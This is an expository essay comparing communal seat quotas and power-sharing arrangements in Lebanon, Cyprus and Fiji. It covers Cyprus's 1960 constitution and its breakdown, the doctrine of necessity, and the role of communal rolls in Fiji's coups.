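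Parity may also let Christians, whose share of the population is shrinking, feel safe. Haber, the pollster, told The Nation that if seats followed the real numbers, "Lebanon won't be Lebanon anymore", since the country depends on a reconciliation between Christians and Muslims. According to an actuary's projection in The Monthly, Christians would be 27 per cent of citizens in 2081. If their seats declined with their numbers, they would have good reason to leave or to seek a separate state. The Muslim majority is itself divided, and many Sunnis and Shia would not regard more seats for the other group as a gain.

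Lebanese governments still treat a census as dangerous, even though parity between Christians and Muslims is not supposed to depend on numbers. One reason is the division of seats within each half. Another is the fear of a new settlement that would split seats equally among Christians, Sunnis and Shia, cutting the Christian share from 50 to about 33 per cent. That would be close to the Christian share of the population. An official count would be the best argument for the change, so the promise not to count helps protect parity.

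Maktabi calls the result "exclusionary stability". She accepts that Lebanese communities have to share power, but objects that the existing arrangement has turned a past agreement into a permanent requirement. It mostly disadvantages people who did not sign the agreements, including the children of Lebanese mothers, families without papers, and Shia and Sunni citizens, who elect fewer members per head. It also disadvantages citizens who would prefer to belong to no sect in politics and who have had a constitutional promise of a different system since 1990.

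She also thinks the danger is exaggerated. Everyone in Lebanon already knows that Muslims are the majority, she told The Nation, and "the census will not make a revolution". She may be right, but rival parties can now each use their own estimate, and an official result would give them all the same figure to bargain over. A safer test would be a census of residents that left out religion, which would help hospitals and schools without affecting the quota. Lebanon has not managed even this, which suggests that the refusal to count now protects other interests besides Christian seats.

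## Cyprus: 30 per cent of posts for 18 per cent of the people

Cyprus became independent of Britain on 16 August 1960 with a constitution that gave its Turkish minority far more than a proportional share of public posts. Lebanon's seat ratio, by contrast, was roughly proportional when leaders agreed it in 1943 and diverged from the population only over decades. By the end of January 1964, the Turkish Cypriots had left almost every office the Cypriot constitution reserved for them.

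About four-fifths of the islanders were Greek Cypriots, most of them Orthodox Christians. The Turkish Cypriots, who were Muslims, lived scattered across the island in villages and mixed towns. In the 1950s Greek Cypriots fought the British for *enosis*, the union of Cyprus with Greece. Turkish Cypriots feared that the majority would dominate them once the British left, and from 1956 they demanded their own self-determination, which would probably have meant partition. According to the constitutional lawyer Papastylianos in *The role of “smallness” in the Cyprus constitutional breakdown of 1963*, the Greek and Turkish foreign ministers negotiated a compromise in secret, with no Cypriot present. Their prime ministers approved it at Zurich in February 1959. Archbishop Makarios, the Greek Cypriot leader, and Fazıl Küçük, the Turkish Cypriot leader, accepted it in London later that month.

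### The shares, the vetoes and the locks

Country Studies' *1960 Constitution* sets the quotas beside the census of 1960. The last column gives the Turkish Cypriots' representation ratio.

| | Greek Cypriots | Turkish Cypriots | Turkish Cypriot ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, 1960 | 77% | 18.3% | |
| House of Representatives | 35 seats | 15 seats | 1.64 |
| Council of Ministers | 7 | 3 | 1.64 |
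| Public service | 70% | 30% | 1.64 |
| Police and gendarmerie, after an initial period | 70% | 30% | 1.64 |
| Army of 2,000 | 60% | 40% | 2.19 |

Armenians, Maronites and Roman Catholics had to join one of the two communities, and all three groups chose the Greek one. If everyone else is counted as Greek, Turkish Cypriots had about 1.9 times as many House seats per head as Greek Cypriots. Lebanese Christians had a similar advantage over Lebanese Muslims, about 1.8 times on the 2006 figures.

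Each community elected its own members from its own communal roll. The constitution, reproduced in ICL's *Cyprus Constitution* (1960), adds that the 70:30 proportion "shall be independent of any statistical data". Cyprus could therefore hold a census without endangering anyone's seats, whereas Lebanese governments protected their quota by never collecting new figures.

Turkish Cypriots also had vetoes. The president, always a Greek Cypriot, and the vice-president, always a Turkish Cypriot, could each block any law or cabinet decision on foreign affairs, defence or security. On other matters they could only send a decision back for reconsideration. Changes to the electoral law, laws on municipalities and laws imposing taxes or duties needed separate majorities among the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members of the fifty-seat House, so eight Turkish Cypriot members could block a tax.

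That power did not depend on the quota. If the Turkish Cypriots had held nine seats, roughly their proportional share, five members could still have blocked the same tax.

The quotas had unusually strong protection, both in the constitution and from foreign powers. Nobody could amend the articles taken from the Zurich agreement. Amending any other article required the votes of two-thirds of the members from each community, so six Turkish Cypriot members could block a change. Greece, Turkey and Britain also guaranteed the basic articles in a Treaty of Guarantee. *The Constitution*, a history by the United Nations force in Cyprus (UNFICYP), explains that the three had to consult one another after a breach. If they could not agree on joint action, each could act alone, but only to restore the settlement.

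### Four disputes, 1960–63

The first quarrel was over jobs. Faustmann reports in *Independence Postponed* that Greek Cypriots held more than 78 per cent of public posts in 1959. To reach 70:30 without dismissing any of them, the government would have had to enlarge the service by at least 11 per cent and give every new post to a Turkish Cypriot. Makarios wanted to fill the quota gradually and hire only qualified Turkish Cypriots, who were scarce because their community had less schooling on average. Küçük and his ally Rauf Denktash insisted on the full quota at once. Days before independence the two sides agreed to complete it within five months, but the Greek Cypriots missed the deadline.

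Greek Cypriots defended the delay by citing the words "so far as this will be practically possible". On a plain reading, those words give them little support, because they appear in the paragraph about spreading Turkish Cypriots through every grade of the service, and the paragraph that fixes the overall 70:30 ratio has no such condition. Even routine appointments were difficult, because a commission of seven Greek and three Turkish Cypriots decided which community should fill each vacancy, and the decision needed at least two Turkish Cypriot votes. Without them, the vacancy went to the Supreme Constitutional Court.

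Turkish Cypriot members of the House had no power to fill posts, but they could block tax laws. In 1961 they voted against extending the existing tax law and then against an income tax bill. Papastylianos, in *The Causes of the 1963 Constitutional Breakdown*, treats these votes as retaliation for the unfilled quota. The Greek Cypriot-run House of Representatives complains in its *Historical review* that they left the republic without such legislation for four years. Instead, each community's elected chamber, which dealt mainly with schools and religion, used its own power to tax that community.

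The refusal was so effective because the constitution gave colonial tax laws an expiry date. In most parliaments the old law stays in force when members cannot agree on a new one, but in Cyprus it lapsed. Lebanese politicians could protect their quota by doing nothing, while inaction in Cyprus left the state without laws that it needed to run.

The army was never formed. The constitution fixed its size and its 60:40 ratio of Greek to Turkish Cypriots but did not specify whether the two groups should serve in the same units. In August 1961 the seven Greek Cypriot ministers outvoted the three Turkish Cypriots and chose a single mixed army. Küçük vetoed the decision. Armed groups on both sides, some dating from the 1950s, remained outside the state's control.

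The fourth dispute, over municipalities, did the most damage. In 1958 Turkish Cypriots set up their own municipal authorities in the five largest towns, and the constitution required separate municipalities there, subject to review within four years. The Turkish Cypriots wanted control of their own districts. The Greek Cypriots would accept only separate councils, each serving its own people wherever they lived, because they saw a Turkish-run territory as the first step to partition. The two communities' homes and property were also mixed, so nobody could draw a boundary that both sides would accept.

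The two leaders once came close to a settlement. On 24 December 1962 the Turkish Cypriot side accepted a one-year trial of joint councils, with strong representation and generous funding for its community. At the next meeting Küçük read a statement withdrawing that acceptance. British and American diplomats believed the new Turkish ambassador was responsible for the change.

A week later the temporary municipal law was due to expire, and the Greek Cypriot members voted down a Turkish Cypriot bill to extend it. The requirement for separate majorities thus gave the larger community a veto too. Cyprus began 1963 with no legal municipalities. The Greek Cypriot ministers appointed development boards to run the towns, and the Turkish communal chamber passed a law to keep its own councils.

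The dispute went to the Supreme Constitutional Court, which had one Greek Cypriot judge, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a neutral president, the German professor Ernst Forsthoff. On 25 April 1963, the court annulled both measures. By a majority, it ruled that the constitution made separate municipalities compulsory, but it could not make the House pass a law to create them. Forsthoff resigned within a month. According to one account, he was angry because Makarios had said he would not follow the court's rulings. In his letter, however, Forsthoff said he was resigning because detectives had been following his assistant.

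### Thirteen points and the violence of December

On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen amendments. They would have abolished both leaders' vetoes and the separate majorities, unified the municipalities, courts and security forces, and had the whole House elect its president and vice-president. They would also have reduced the Turkish Cypriot share of the public service and the forces. The Turkish Cypriots would have kept their communal chamber, and the vice-president would have gained the right to stand in for the president.

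Makarios argued that the existing constitution obstructed the state and was driving the communities apart. The Turkish Cypriot chamber replied that the Greek Cypriots had never tried in good faith to apply it. The chamber also argued that the republic rested on two communities and that Makarios's proposals would have turned one of them into a minority. Faustmann broadly agrees about the proposals' effect and considers the abolition of the vetoes and separate majorities the most important proposed change.

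Cyprus had no lawful way to adopt the whole package. The Zurich agreement had fixed the structure of government, and the constitution barred any change to the articles taken from that agreement, even if every Cypriot agreed. Turkey, one of the guarantors, rejected the proposals before Küçük answered.

Fighting broke out on 21 December, after police officers killed two Turkish Cypriots. By 1 January, 136 Turkish Cypriots and 30 Greek Cypriots were dead, according to figures that Papastylianos cites. About 25,000 Turkish Cypriots, a quarter of the community, left 104 villages for armed enclaves. Turkey's small garrison left its camp and took up positions north of Nicosia, the capital. British troops began patrolling a ceasefire line through the city, and in March 1964 the Security Council approved a United Nations force.

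### Two accounts of the departure

The Turkish Cypriot ministers, members of the House and civil servants stopped working in the common institutions in those weeks. The parliament's history says that they withdrew. The Cyprus government's *The Cyprus Question* presents the departure as part of a Turkish plan and says that the Turkish Cypriot leadership pressed people to move into enclaves to prepare for partition. It quotes Küçük as telling foreign reporters on 30 December that the constitution was dead: "Call it partition if you like".

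Turkish Cypriots have always described the same events as an expulsion. They say that armed Greek Cypriots drove them out, that officials could not reach their offices without risking their lives, and that the government then stopped paying them. They also point to July 1965, when Turkish Cypriot members asked through the United Nations to return to the House. Its president, Glafkos Clerides, said they could return only if they accepted the laws passed in their absence and the end of separate majorities.

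The two accounts are largely compatible. A leadership that wanted its own administration may well have discouraged people from going back, and they had good reason to be afraid. Most of the dead were Turkish Cypriots, and UNFICYP reported kidnappings and the killing of hostages in early 1964. The episode of 1965 matters more for the history of the quota because, whatever had caused the departure, the Greek Cypriots were by then offering a return to the seats without the veto that had made those seats powerful.

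### What population change cannot explain

Nobody counted the population again between the 1960 census and the breakdown, but the two communities' shares could not have changed by much. Suppose the Greek Cypriot population grew 1.5 percentage points a year faster than the Turkish Cypriot one, as in the earlier worked example. Over those forty months the Turkish Cypriot share would have fallen from 18.3 to about 17.6 per cent, and the ratio of its posts to its population share would have risen from 1.64 to about 1.71. Greek Cypriots who called the quota unfair were objecting to the figures both sides had known when they signed, and none of the disputes was about a later change in population.

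The size of the quota is a more plausible cause of the state's collapse, but only the dispute over jobs depended on it. Most Greek Cypriots regarded 30 per cent of the posts as an unjustified privilege, and the dispute set off the tax boycott. Faustmann finds that Turkish Cypriots had almost reached 30 per cent of the public service by December 1963, so the state collapsed just as the practical problem was nearing a solution. With a proportional share of nine seats and two ministers, the Turkish Cypriots could still have blocked taxes, vetoed the army and demanded their own municipalities. Lebanon has kept a similar imbalance in seats for decades.

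The vetoes therefore explain more of the breakdown than the shares do. Papastylianos counts 31 articles that required the agreement or participation of both communities, and finds no procedure for cases where one of them refused. Vetoes do not always lead to breakdown, since Belgium's language groups also have them and Belgium has survived. In Cyprus, politicians used them against laws that any state needs, which suggests that they disagreed about something more basic than taxes.

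Greek Cypriots usually blamed how the constitution was made. Makarios said that in London he had faced a choice between signing and rejecting the agreement "with all the grave consequences which would have ensued". Foreign governments did write the core of the constitution, and neither community voted on it in a referendum. But foreign governments later wrote the core of Bosnia's constitution too, and it has kept its quotas. The Turkish Cypriots had the same text imposed on them and regarded it as their protection. Makarios also won the presidency in December 1959 with 67 per cent of the vote, against an opponent some of whose backers were determined to overthrow the agreements. Papastylianos concludes, reasonably, that the outside drafting mattered mainly because the two communities understood it so differently.

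That difference came from what each side wanted and feared. On 1 April 1960, months before independence, Makarios called the agreements a "bastion and starting point for peaceful campaigns" and said that Greek Cypriot hopes were not yet fulfilled. Turkish Cypriots took this to mean that the campaign for union would go on. Greek Cypriots had reason to suspect that the Turkish Cypriot underground was arming, because in October 1959 the British navy had searched a Turkish vessel, the *Deniz*, off the coast and found ammunition. Separate municipalities would otherwise have been little more than an expensive way to run five small towns, but these fears made every boundary look like a future frontier and every veto given up look like a step towards union with Greece.

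Outside powers made compromise harder. In early 1960 the two communities' leaders cooperated against Britain over the size of its military bases. Turkish officials complained to the British ambassador that Küçük was developing an "island mentality", and their foreign minister pressed Küçük until he complied. The reversal of December 1962 may have been a second case, but the only evidence is what foreign diplomats believed at the time.

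Domestic politics gave neither leader much reason to resist such pressure. In 1960 the candidates with the most votes in each district took all of its seats, and Küçük's party won every Turkish Cypriot seat. On the Greek side, Makarios guaranteed the communist party, AKEL, five seats in return for its support. Papastylianos argues that the lack of competing parties made each community face the other as a single bloc. Cyprus also lacked both conditions that Lijphart considers most important for power-sharing, because one community was a large majority and was also richer.

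The most convincing explanation is that leaders who wanted union or partition did not expect the state to last, so they had little to lose by blocking it, and their constitutional vetoes let them block almost everything. The quota was their first occasion to do so. Faustmann cautions that Turkey was too strong after 1958 for Greek Cypriots to have obtained a constitution with weaker guarantees. If so, the realistic alternative to this constitution was no agreement.

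### What the guarantors did

The Treaty of Guarantee was supposed to protect the settlement from the majority, but its only real sanction was force, which was poorly suited to a dispute over unfilled posts or an expired municipal law. Papastylianos doubts that failing to apply an article counted as an attempt to change it. Two of the three guarantors each backed a different side. On 1 January 1964 Makarios announced that he intended to abrogate the treaty, which confirmed Turkish Cypriot fears.

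On 15 July 1974 the military government in Athens backed a coup against Makarios by supporters of union. Turkey invaded five days later, using its claimed right of intervention, and eventually occupied about 37 per cent of the island. According to the Greek Cypriot parliament, a third of the population lost their homes. Turkish Cypriots from the south moved north over the following year.

A foreign guarantor with its own interests can protect a community without restoring its quota. The intervention stopped the union that the treaty forbade, but it did not restore the state of affairs the treaty was meant to protect. No Turkish Cypriot returned to the House or the cabinet. The community gained a territory instead of its 30 per cent of posts, and in 1983 its leaders declared the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognises.

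### Empty seats and the doctrine of necessity

The Greek Cypriots kept the republic going without the Turkish Cypriots. The House needed only a third of its members present, so the 35 who remained could meet and pass ordinary laws. Greek Cypriots took over the three Turkish Cypriot ministries. The two highest courts were harder to keep running because each needed a Turkish Cypriot judge and a neutral president. In July 1964 the House merged them into a new Supreme Court.

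Turkish Cypriot defendants soon challenged the new appeal court. Police had arrested four young men in the Kyrenia mountains with loaded rifles, and the attorney-general appealed when a district judge granted them bail. Their lawyer argued that the appeal court did not legally exist, because parliament had created it in breach of the constitution and the government had not published the law in Turkish. In *The Attorney-General of the Republic v. Mustafa Ibrahim and Others* (1964), published in the Cyprus Law Reports, the three judges unanimously read into the constitution a doctrine of necessity, which lets a state depart from its written rules when an emergency makes them impossible to follow. They upheld the new court and cancelled the bail.

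One of the judges, Josephides, said there had to be an imperative necessity and no other remedy, and the measure had to be proportionate and last only as long as the emergency. The last condition has turned out to be weak, because the emergency has lasted more than sixty years.

By 1985 parliament had too much work for its members and decided to expand from 50 seats to 80. The constitution required the consent of two-thirds of the Turkish Cypriot members, but there were none, so parliament also relied on the doctrine of necessity here. It allocated 56 seats to Greek Cypriots and 24 to Turkish Cypriots, exactly 70:30, and left the 24 empty.

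The Greek Cypriots had a political reason to keep this number, because abolishing the Turkish Cypriot seats would have undermined their claim that their state is the republic of 1960, temporarily without one of its communities. The House kept the quota but set aside the right of consent that was supposed to protect it. The Turkish Cypriot representation ratio remained well above 1 on paper, even though no Turkish Cypriot members were sitting.

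The empty seats most harmed the few Turkish Cypriots who lived in the south. Ibrahim Aziz, who lived in the government-controlled part of Nicosia, applied to vote in the parliamentary election of May 2001. The interior ministry refused because the constitution barred a Turkish Cypriot from the Greek roll, and there was no Turkish roll. Aziz appealed to the Supreme Court, asking it to apply the doctrine of necessity, which had already allowed the state to create a court and 30 more seats. The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal, saying that filling such a gap was a matter for parliament.

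The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Aziz v. Cyprus* (2004) sets out the government's defence. About 1,089 Turkish Cypriots lived in the south. The government said that if they had elected the Turkish Cypriot members, less than 2 per cent of the population would have controlled 30 per cent of the House, which would have been "intolerably undemocratic". The concern was valid, since 24 seats would have meant one member for every 45 people. But it was a reason not to let this small group fill all the reserved seats, whereas Aziz had asked only to join the roll that everyone else used.

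The court ruled that Cyprus had impaired the very essence of the right to vote. It also found discrimination, because the difference in treatment "resulted from the very fact" that Aziz was a Turkish Cypriot (quoted in Council of Europe, *Aziz v. Cyprus*, 2004). In 2006 parliament let Turkish Cypriots living in the south vote and stand for the 56 occupied seats. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers accepted the reform and closed the case in 2007 (*Resolution CM/ResDH(2007)77*). Aziz could now vote alongside other citizens, but the 24 seats reserved for Turkish Cypriots stayed empty.

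### Population and political equality after 1974

Population change became a serious issue only after the quota had stopped working. Since 1974 many people from Turkey have settled in the north and had children there. A census by the Turkish Cypriot authorities in 2011 counted about 286,000 permanent residents, and later estimates are much higher. Greek Cypriot governments regard the settlement as unlawful and do not accept that it can enlarge the Turkish Cypriot community. Many Turkish Cypriots also worry that newcomers will outnumber them. As in Lebanon, the dispute is over who should be included in the count. In the talks of 2015–17 the Greek Cypriot president, Nicos Anastasiades, spoke of a reunited state with about 800,000 Greek Cypriot citizens and 220,000 Turkish Cypriots, who would make up about 22 per cent of the total.

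Negotiators have tried to make the settlement less dependent on such figures by appealing to "political equality". Under a 1990 United Nations definition, which the Security Council later endorsed, this means that both communities must approve the constitution and take an effective part in federal decisions, and that the federal government cannot act against the interests of either. It does not require equal numbers in every federal body. The United Nations plan of 2004 proposed a senate with equal numbers from each side and a lower chamber based more closely on population. About 65 per cent of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted the plan, but 76 per cent of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it.

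When the leaders met in Geneva in March 2025, the Turkish Cypriot side, under Ersin Tatar, was demanding recognition as a separate sovereign state. Tufan Erhürman, who favours a federation, defeated Tatar in October. He wanted Greek Cypriots to accept political equality, including a presidency that rotates between the communities, before formal negotiations began. In December Erhürman and the Greek Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, declared that their aim was a solution with political equality as the Security Council's resolutions describe it. Their contacts continued into 2026.

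It is harder to agree on what counts as effective participation in decisions. Turkish Cypriots have asked that important federal decisions require at least one favourable vote from their side. Many Greek Cypriots see this as the same veto that blocked taxes in 1961. Earlier rounds of talks therefore also discussed a procedure for breaking deadlocks, which the 1960 constitution lacked.

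## Fiji: separate voters' rolls and repeated coups

Unlike the Turkish Cypriots or any Lebanese community, indigenous Fijians had an army drawn almost entirely from their own ranks. Fiji has had four constitutions since independence from Britain in 1970. The first three gave fixed numbers of seats and separate voters' rolls to indigenous Fijians and to Indo-Fijians, the descendants of migrants from India. The fourth, adopted in 2013, has neither. Soldiers overthrew elected governments in 1987 and 2006, and armed men helped by an army unit overthrew another in 2000.

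### The colonial rolls and the doctrine of paramountcy

Fiji's principal chiefs ceded the islands to Britain in 1874. The first resident governor, Arthur Gordon, ruled indigenous Fijians through their chiefs and set up what became the Great Council of Chiefs to advise him. He also kept most of the land under indigenous ownership. Starting in 1879, the government brought in about 60,000 indentured labourers from India to work on sugar plantations so that the colony would pay for itself (Cottrell and Ghai, in *Between Coups*). Many stayed after their contracts ended.

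Colonial officials came to hold that the interests of indigenous Fijians were paramount, meaning that they came first when they conflicted with those of other communities. Officials traced this principle to the deed of cession, although the deed promised only to recognise the chiefs' rights so far as British sovereignty allowed. Indian leaders could cite a written promise made in 1875 by Lord Salisbury, the British minister responsible for India, that labourers who settled in the colonies would have privileges in no way inferior to those of other subjects. At first, paramountcy mainly protected land and custom. Politicians later turned it into a claim that indigenous Fijians should always govern.

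The colony's legislature followed another principle, that each group should have equal representation whatever its size. The historian Brij Lal, in *Islands of turmoil* (2006), describes an official picture of Fiji as a three-legged stool, with indigenous Fijians supplying the land, Indo-Fijians the labour and Europeans the capital. In 1904 only Europeans could elect members of the Legislative Council. From 1929 Indo-Fijians elected three members on a communal roll, and those members promptly walked out to demand a common roll. By 1937 the council had five members from each group. Europeans were about 2 per cent of the population, so their representation ratio was roughly 16.

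Indigenous Fijians could not vote for their own members until 1963. Before then, the chiefs chose candidates for them, so for most of the colonial period the separate seats for indigenous Fijians in effect represented their chiefs.

### Which community was larger

Indo-Fijians came to outnumber indigenous Fijians in the 1940s. In July 1946 a European member of the council moved that the government reaffirm the deed of cession as a safeguard for the indigenous people. The census a few months later confirmed the change, and Indo-Fijians remained the larger group for more than forty years.

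| Census | Indigenous Fijians | Indo-Fijians | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 45.5% | 46.4% | 8.1% |
| 1956 | 42.8% | 49.0% | 8.2% |
| 1966 | 42.4% | 50.5% | 7.0% |
| 1976 | 44.2% | 49.8% | 6.0% |
| 1986 | 46.0% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| 1996 | 51.1% | 43.6% | 5.3% |
| 2007 | 56.8% | 37.5% | 5.7% |

The shares for 1966 to 1996 are based on the totals in Cottrell and Ghai. Only the 1966 census showed an Indo-Fijian majority, and it was very small.

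The population balance was already shifting towards indigenous Fijians before the first coup, because Indo-Fijians were having fewer children. Between 1976 and 1986 the indigenous population grew by about 2.4 per cent a year and the Indo-Fijian population by about 1.7 per cent. If both rates had continued, indigenous Fijians would have become the larger group again in about 1995. The coups made this happen sooner, since more than 100,000 people left Fiji in the following two decades, most of them Indo-Fijians. The number of Indo-Fijians fell by about 12,000 between 1986 and 1996, even though births still exceeded deaths.

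Fiji's 2017 census counted 884,887 people, but the government did not publish the totals by ethnic group. Estimates since then put Indo-Fijians at about a third of the population. Withholding the ethnic totals is less politically risky than in Lebanon because no seat in Fiji now depends on them.

### The seats under each constitution

At the independence talks, the mainly Indo-Fijian National Federation Party wanted a common roll, while the mainly indigenous Alliance Party wanted to keep communal rolls. Four active members from each party negotiated in secret in 1969, and there was no referendum on the result. Cottrell and Ghai cite fear of violence as one reason, after recent riots in Mauritius, which many thought similar to Fiji.

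The 1970 constitution created a House of Representatives with 52 members, 22 of them indigenous, 22 Indo-Fijian and eight "general" (mostly Europeans, people of part-European descent and Chinese). Voters on the three communal rolls chose 27 of these members. The other 25 held "national" seats, each reserved for a candidate from one community but elected by all voters in the constituency. Lebanon fills all its parliamentary seats this way. In the Senate, the Great Council of Chiefs nominated eight of the 22 members, and Parliament could not change laws protecting indigenous land and custom without the consent of most of those eight.

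The table gives the seats and the resulting representation ratios under each constitution with communal rolls. For 1997, it covers only the 46 communal seats, because candidates from any community could win the other 25.

| Constitution | Seats: indigenous / Indo-Fijian / others | Census used | Indigenous ratio | Indo-Fijian ratio | Others' ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 22 / 22 / 8 | 1966 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 2.18 |
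| | | 1986 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 2.95 |
| 1990 | 37 / 27 / 6 | 1986 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 1.64 |
| | | 1996 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 1.61 |
| 1997 | 23 / 19 / 4 | 1996 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.64 |
| | | 2007 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 1.53 |

Parity in 1970 gave indigenous Fijians 22 seats, almost exactly their proportional share. The general voters' surplus seats came out of the Indo-Fijians' proportional share. The surplus was actually larger than the table shows, because some Pacific Islanders counted as "others" in the census voted on the indigenous roll. General voters usually supported the Alliance, so their extra seats also made it more likely that an indigenous-led party would govern.

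The parties had agreed to reconsider the electoral system after the first election. In 1975 a royal commission under the British lawyer Harry Street proposed opening the 25 national seats to candidates of any community. The Alliance was not interested. The National Federation Party accused it of bad faith, but Cottrell and Ghai report a suggestion that the National Federation Party was privately content to keep parity because it expected the Indo-Fijian share of the population to fall. On that reading, both parties wanted fixed seat numbers, the Alliance because they produced Alliance governments and the National Federation Party because they would protect Indo-Fijian representation. They would eventually have done so, since by 2007 the 19 Indo-Fijian communal seats in the 1997 constitution were more than that community's share of the population would have earned.

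### 1987: two coups in one year

The Alliance governed from independence under Ratu Kamisese Mara, a high chief. It nearly lost office in 1977, when an indigenous nationalist party split its vote and the National Federation Party won exactly half the seats. The governor-general offered the premiership to the National Federation Party's leader, but the party's members argued among themselves for several days, and the governor-general appointed Mara instead. Cottrell and Ghai suggest that Fiji might otherwise have had its first coup ten years earlier.

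The Fiji Labour Party, which trade unionists founded in 1985, tried to organise voters by class. Its leader, Timoci Bavadra, was an indigenous doctor from the west of the main island. In April 1987 Labour and the National Federation Party fought the election as a coalition and won 28 of the 52 seats. The Alliance won more of the communal seats, 15 to 12, but the coalition won overall because it took 16 of the 25 national seats, with solid Indo-Fijian support and a small swing among indigenous voters around the capital, Suva. Bavadra appointed seven indigenous and seven Indo-Fijian ministers.

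Within days, a protest movement formed under the name Taukei, meaning the indigenous people. Two thousand of its supporters met and drew up a petition demanding that indigenous Fijians "must always control the government to safeguard their special status and rights". On 14 May 1987 Lieutenant Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka, the third-ranking officer in the army, led soldiers into parliament and arrested the government. Rabuka said he had acted to protect indigenous rights and prevent bloodshed.

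The new government could hardly have removed those rights. The chiefs' senators could veto changes to the laws protecting those rights, and the coalition was far short of the majority needed to amend the constitution. But it could appoint the prime minister and cabinet, and none of the indigenous guarantees covered those posts.

A committee dominated by Alliance and chiefly nominees then proposed a legislature of 67 members, plus up to four nominated by the prime minister. Of the 67, 36 would have been indigenous members, all of them elected communally or named by the chiefs. Meanwhile, the governor-general persuaded the two main parties to form an interim government together. Rabuka carried out a second coup on 25 September, the day they were to announce the agreement, and declared Fiji a republic. The second coup is better evidence of the army's aims than the first, because Rabuka was preventing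 a compromise that the leading indigenous party had accepted.

### 1990 and 1997: a guaranteed majority and its partial undoing

The unelected government that followed issued a new constitution in 1990. It abolished the national seats, gave indigenous Fijians 37 of the 70 seats in the House, let the chiefs nominate 24 of the 34 senators and reserved the office of prime minister for an indigenous Fijian. Rural provinces elected 32 of the 37 indigenous members, while the towns, where about a third of indigenous Fijians already lived, elected only five.

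Indo-Fijian members could still influence who governed when the guaranteed indigenous majority in the House was divided. After the 1992 election, rival indigenous leaders competed for the premiership, and Rabuka won it by promising to review the constitution in return for the votes of Labour's Indo-Fijian members.

Rabuka and the leader of the National Federation Party, Jai Ram Reddy, later built a working relationship. A commission chaired by Paul Reeves, a former governor-general of New Zealand, recommended that 45 of 70 seats be open to all candidates and voters and that only 25 stay communal. Parliament instead adopted 46 communal and 25 open seats. Every member who voted on this had won a communal seat. The Great Council of Chiefs approved the 1997 constitution, which also entitled any party with at least a tenth of the seats in the House to a share of cabinet posts.

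Fiji adopted the alternative vote for both kinds of seat. Voters rank the candidates, and officials redistribute the votes of the weakest until someone has a majority. Horowitz and others recommended this system to reward moderation, since a candidate may need second preferences from another community. In Fiji most voters ticked a party's box and let its officials rank the rest. Labour made deals with indigenous parties that wanted to defeat Rabuka, and in the 1999 election it won 37 of 71 seats with about a third of first preferences. The two parties that had negotiated the compromise, Rabuka's and Reddy's, lost the most under the system they had adopted to reward it. Rabuka's won about a fifth of first preferences but only eight seats, and Reddy's won about a seventh but no seats.

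### 2000: an attack by civilians and soldiers

Labour's leader, Mahendra Chaudhry, became the first Indo-Fijian prime minister, but more than half of his ministers were indigenous. On 19 May 2000 George Speight, a businessman of part-European descent, entered parliament with members of an elite army unit and took the government hostage. Speight claimed to be acting for indigenous rights. Chaudhry's government had removed him as chairman of the state timber company, and he was facing criminal charges. During the crisis, gangs attacked Indo-Fijian farming families inland from Suva.

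The army's commander, Frank Bainimarama, took power at the end of May and announced that the constitution no longer applied. He negotiated the release of the hostages after 56 days in captivity. Soldiers then arrested Speight, who was later convicted of treason. The army installed Laisenia Qarase, an indigenous banker, as interim prime minister rather than restoring Chaudhry. The courts restored the 1997 constitution in March 2001, and Qarase won the election later that year.

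By 2000, indigenous Fijians had been a majority of the population for several years. Lal records that the Great Council of Chiefs approved the constitution and then supported people who wanted to abolish it. The communal seats gave indigenous Fijians nearly a proportional share, and the chiefs' nominees still held a veto in the Senate, so the Council cannot have been objecting to either. As in 1987, the settlement lasted until an election brought in a prime minister whom indigenous nationalists would not accept.

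### 2006: a coup that ended the rolls

The next coup removed a government that most indigenous voters supported. In the May 2006 election, Qarase's party won all 23 indigenous communal seats and 13 open seats, and Labour won all 19 Indo-Fijian communal seats and 12 open seats. Qarase appointed Labour members to the cabinet, as the constitution required.

Bainimarama overthrew this government on 5 December 2006, saying it was corrupt and governed along racial lines. He objected especially to a bill that could have given amnesty to people involved in the events of 2000, and another that would have transferred coastal fishing grounds to indigenous owners. He also had personal reasons. Rebel soldiers had tried to kill him in a mutiny in November 2000, the police were investigating his conduct, and Qarase had tried to find a replacement for him weeks before the coup.

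For more than two years the new rulers claimed to be acting under the 1997 constitution. In April 2009 the Court of Appeal ruled that the takeover had been unlawful, and the president abrogated the constitution the next day. Bainimarama's government later appointed a commission under Yash Ghai to draft a replacement, then discarded most of the draft and wrote its own. The 2013 constitution abolished communal rolls and reserved seats, created a single chamber, and made "Fijian" the name for every citizen. All voters chose from the same open lists of candidates in one nationwide constituency, and parties received seats in proportion to their votes if they won at least 5 per cent.

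No parliament elected from communal rolls had been willing to make this change. The Alliance rejected even Street's partial reform, and parliament scaled back Reeves's proposals in 1997. The army made the change without the consent of either community, and it abolished the Great Council of Chiefs in 2012. A guarantee that legislators have strong reasons to keep may therefore end abruptly if someone outside the legislature can overrule them.

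### Ethnicity, class, chiefs and the army

The coups of 1987 and 2000 had a clear ethnic pattern. Both came after a party with overwhelming Indo-Fijian support and little indigenous support took power. No coup followed the elections that indigenous-led parties won between 1972 and 2001. The 1987 petition stated its ethnic aim openly, and the violence of 2000 was directed at Indo-Fijian families. Anyone who treats ethnicity as merely a cover for other motives would have to explain why so many people responded to ethnic appeals.

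Population change is a weaker explanation. Indigenous Fijians were the smaller group in 1987 but were catching up, and by 2000 they were the majority, so the trend gave coup leaders little reason to fear that their community would become unable to win elections. Theories in which a declining group strikes before it loses power therefore do not fit Fiji well, unless people acted on their beliefs about the trend, which may have lagged behind the census. Lal observes that indigenous Fijians' fear of Indian dominance had faded by 2005, and cites both the population change and their control of the army and civil service as reasons.

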